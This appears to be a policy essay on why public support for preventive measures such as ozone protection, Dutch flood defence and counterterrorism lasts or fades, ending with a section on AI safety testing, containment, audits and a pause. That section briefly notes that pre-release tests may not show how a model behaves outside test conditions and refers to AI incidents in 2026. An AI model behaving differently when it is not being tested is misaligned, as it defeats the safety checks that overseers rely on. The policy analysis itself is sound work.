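Travellers can't tell from watching airport screening whether it works. In 2015, news reports revealed that undercover federal testers had smuggled banned items past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. States have received more than $60 billion in federal preparedness grants since 2001, which also cover natural disasters, with uneven results for local preparedness. In Federal News Network's *Readiness gaps may leave communities vulnerable when the next disaster strikes* (2026), GAO's Chris Currie said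 the grants had built up capabilities tremendously, but that states still met less than 10% of the federal goals in some areas.

Support barely depended on such results. In January 2002, 83% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that defending the country against terrorism should be a top government priority, and 74% still said so in January 2020. Attacks abroad and foiled plots at home regularly reminded people of the danger. Officials who proposed cuts also risked being blamed for the next attack.

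### What went with lasting support

Most of the costs in this table cover different countries and periods, so only their rough size is comparable:

| | Year-2000 repairs | Ozone | Pandemics | Dutch floods | US mitigation grants | Counterterrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 billion or more in the US | $21 billion forecast for the US | $5.4 billion in the US after Ebola | Over €1 billion a year | $4.6 billion selected, 2020–23 | $2.8 trillion in the US, 2002–17 |
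| Who paid | Mostly companies | Producers and customers | Taxpayers | National and local taxpayers | Mostly federal taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Evidence of harm avoided | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Measurable sign of progress | Yes, until the deadline | Yes | Unreliable | Yes | Finished works, but few | Effort, not results |
| Recurring reminders | Not after January 2000 | Yes | Years apart | Yes | Yes, but rare in any one town | Yes |
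| Protected funding | No | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, by law | Partly |
| Organised constituency | Until the deadline | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered disaster | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly local ones | Yes |
| Later support | Ended | Lasted | Rose and fell | Lasted | Cancelled, partly restored | Lasted |

Support lasted for ozone protection, Dutch flood defence and counterterrorism. All three had recurring reminders of the harm and organised groups with a continuing reason to defend the measure. The two probably work together. Reminders keep the public from objecting to the cost, while agencies, contractors or companies defend the measure when the public is thinking about something else.

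A remembered disaster was neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting support. Ozone protection kept its support without one, and pandemic funding declined even after Covid. A measurable sign helped ozone protection and Dutch flood defence, but counterterrorism kept its support without one. Such a sign may do more to show whether a programme deserves support than to win that support. Of the three efforts that kept their support, counterterrorism has the weakest evidence of value for money, so decades of support do not show that a measure works.

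The law protected BRIC's funding, and its supporters were strong enough to win in court, yet the administration stopped the programme for about a year. Supporters were able to restore it but had been unable to deter the administration from cancelling it.

Six chosen cases can suggest causes but can't prove them. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six. A feature can also match the pattern of lasting support by chance. If none of the five features had any effect and each had a 50% chance of being present in any given case, there would still be a 44% chance that at least one would match the pattern in five or more of the six cases.

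Some of the things that seem to sustain support may also be results of it. The Dutch created the Delta Fund sixty years after the flood, so it can't explain why support lasted until then. A programme that survives for decades acquires agencies and contractors who defend it, so some of these defenders are probably a result of lasting support. All six cases are also well known, so the list probably leaves out preventive measures that faded away without an argument.

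### Ways to protect a prevention budget

Legislators who expect public attention to fade can make a measure harder to cut. The six cases include several ways to do this, which protect a measure against different threats.

A dedicated tax keeps prevention from competing with hospitals and schools for funding every year. Dutch water boards have elected members and raise their own money, so a national government looking for savings can't simply take it. But few voters follow what such a specialized body does, so it may spend too much without anyone noticing.

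Dutch law also sets safety standards for the main flood defences and requires regular inspections against them. If a dike fails its inspection, officials have to explain any decision not to repair it, even if the weather has been calm for years. The case for repairs therefore depends on whether the dike meets the standard rather than on whether there has been a flood recently. A separate Delta Commissioner proposes a programme of work to the government each year.

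The American set-aside ties prevention funding to disaster relief, which voters do reward. At 6%, $10 billion of the disaster grants it is based on would produce $600 million for prevention. But a run of quiet years perversely lowers the prevention budget. Officials must also make the transfer, and FEMA's reports showed no new money set aside for BRIC between March 2025 and early 2026. Judge Stearns could forbid FEMA to end BRIC, but his December ruling did not require the agency to award any particular grant or prevent it from replacing BRIC later.

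Governments can also make companies pay, as they did with CFCs. Legislators then have no budget line to cut, although the companies may lobby for repeal.

All these methods protect wasteful programmes as well as useful ones. A legislature could reduce that risk by guaranteeing the money for a fixed period, such as ten years, and requiring an independent review before renewal. Reviewers would need to test the measure itself rather than rely only on the number of years without harm.

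### Which features AI safety measures have

Pre-release tests measure how a model behaves under test conditions, such as how often it helps with a dangerous request. No instrument measures the yearly chance of a catastrophe the way satellites measure ozone. Test scores could falsely reassure people, as the Global Health Security Index did before Covid. Undercover checks like those at American airports would help, because they show whether a safeguard works when the people running it don't expect a test.

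AI incidents, including the break-ins of 2026, have so far given the public plenty of reminders of the danger. Containment that works well will make such incidents rarer, so support for it could fade. Reports of near misses could serve as reminders instead, as the 1995 flood evacuation did in the Netherlands. New York's law leaves out most near misses that injure nobody, so it largely loses this benefit.

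Developers pay for their own testing, containment and security, and in Illinois they will pay for audits, so legislators can't save much public money by ending these duties. The same was true of the limits on CFCs. But DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, and once it did, it had little reason to want them back. An AI developer has to pay for testing again with every new model, and gains from any relaxation of the rules. Federal preemption could also end a state's requirements, however well the state had protected them. Public offices are more exposed to budget cuts than these duties are. Charging auditors fees would make California's register of AI auditors less dependent on the legislature.

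Audits are the most likely of these measures to create their own constituency, because audit firms will earn money from them and want to keep the requirement. The firms may also lobby for frequent, expensive audits that aren't very informative. Support from companies such as Anthropic helps for now, but they could withdraw it if the rules put them at a disadvantage.

People remember no disaster that would build support for AI safety measures aimed at catastrophe. Child-safety rules draw support from deaths that people remember, harms that researchers can count, and parents who will keep campaigning. Limits on data centres draw it from residents who can see the site from their windows. A pause has almost none of the five features. The public has no number to follow, and the developers and investors who bear the cost have more reason to end the pause each month.
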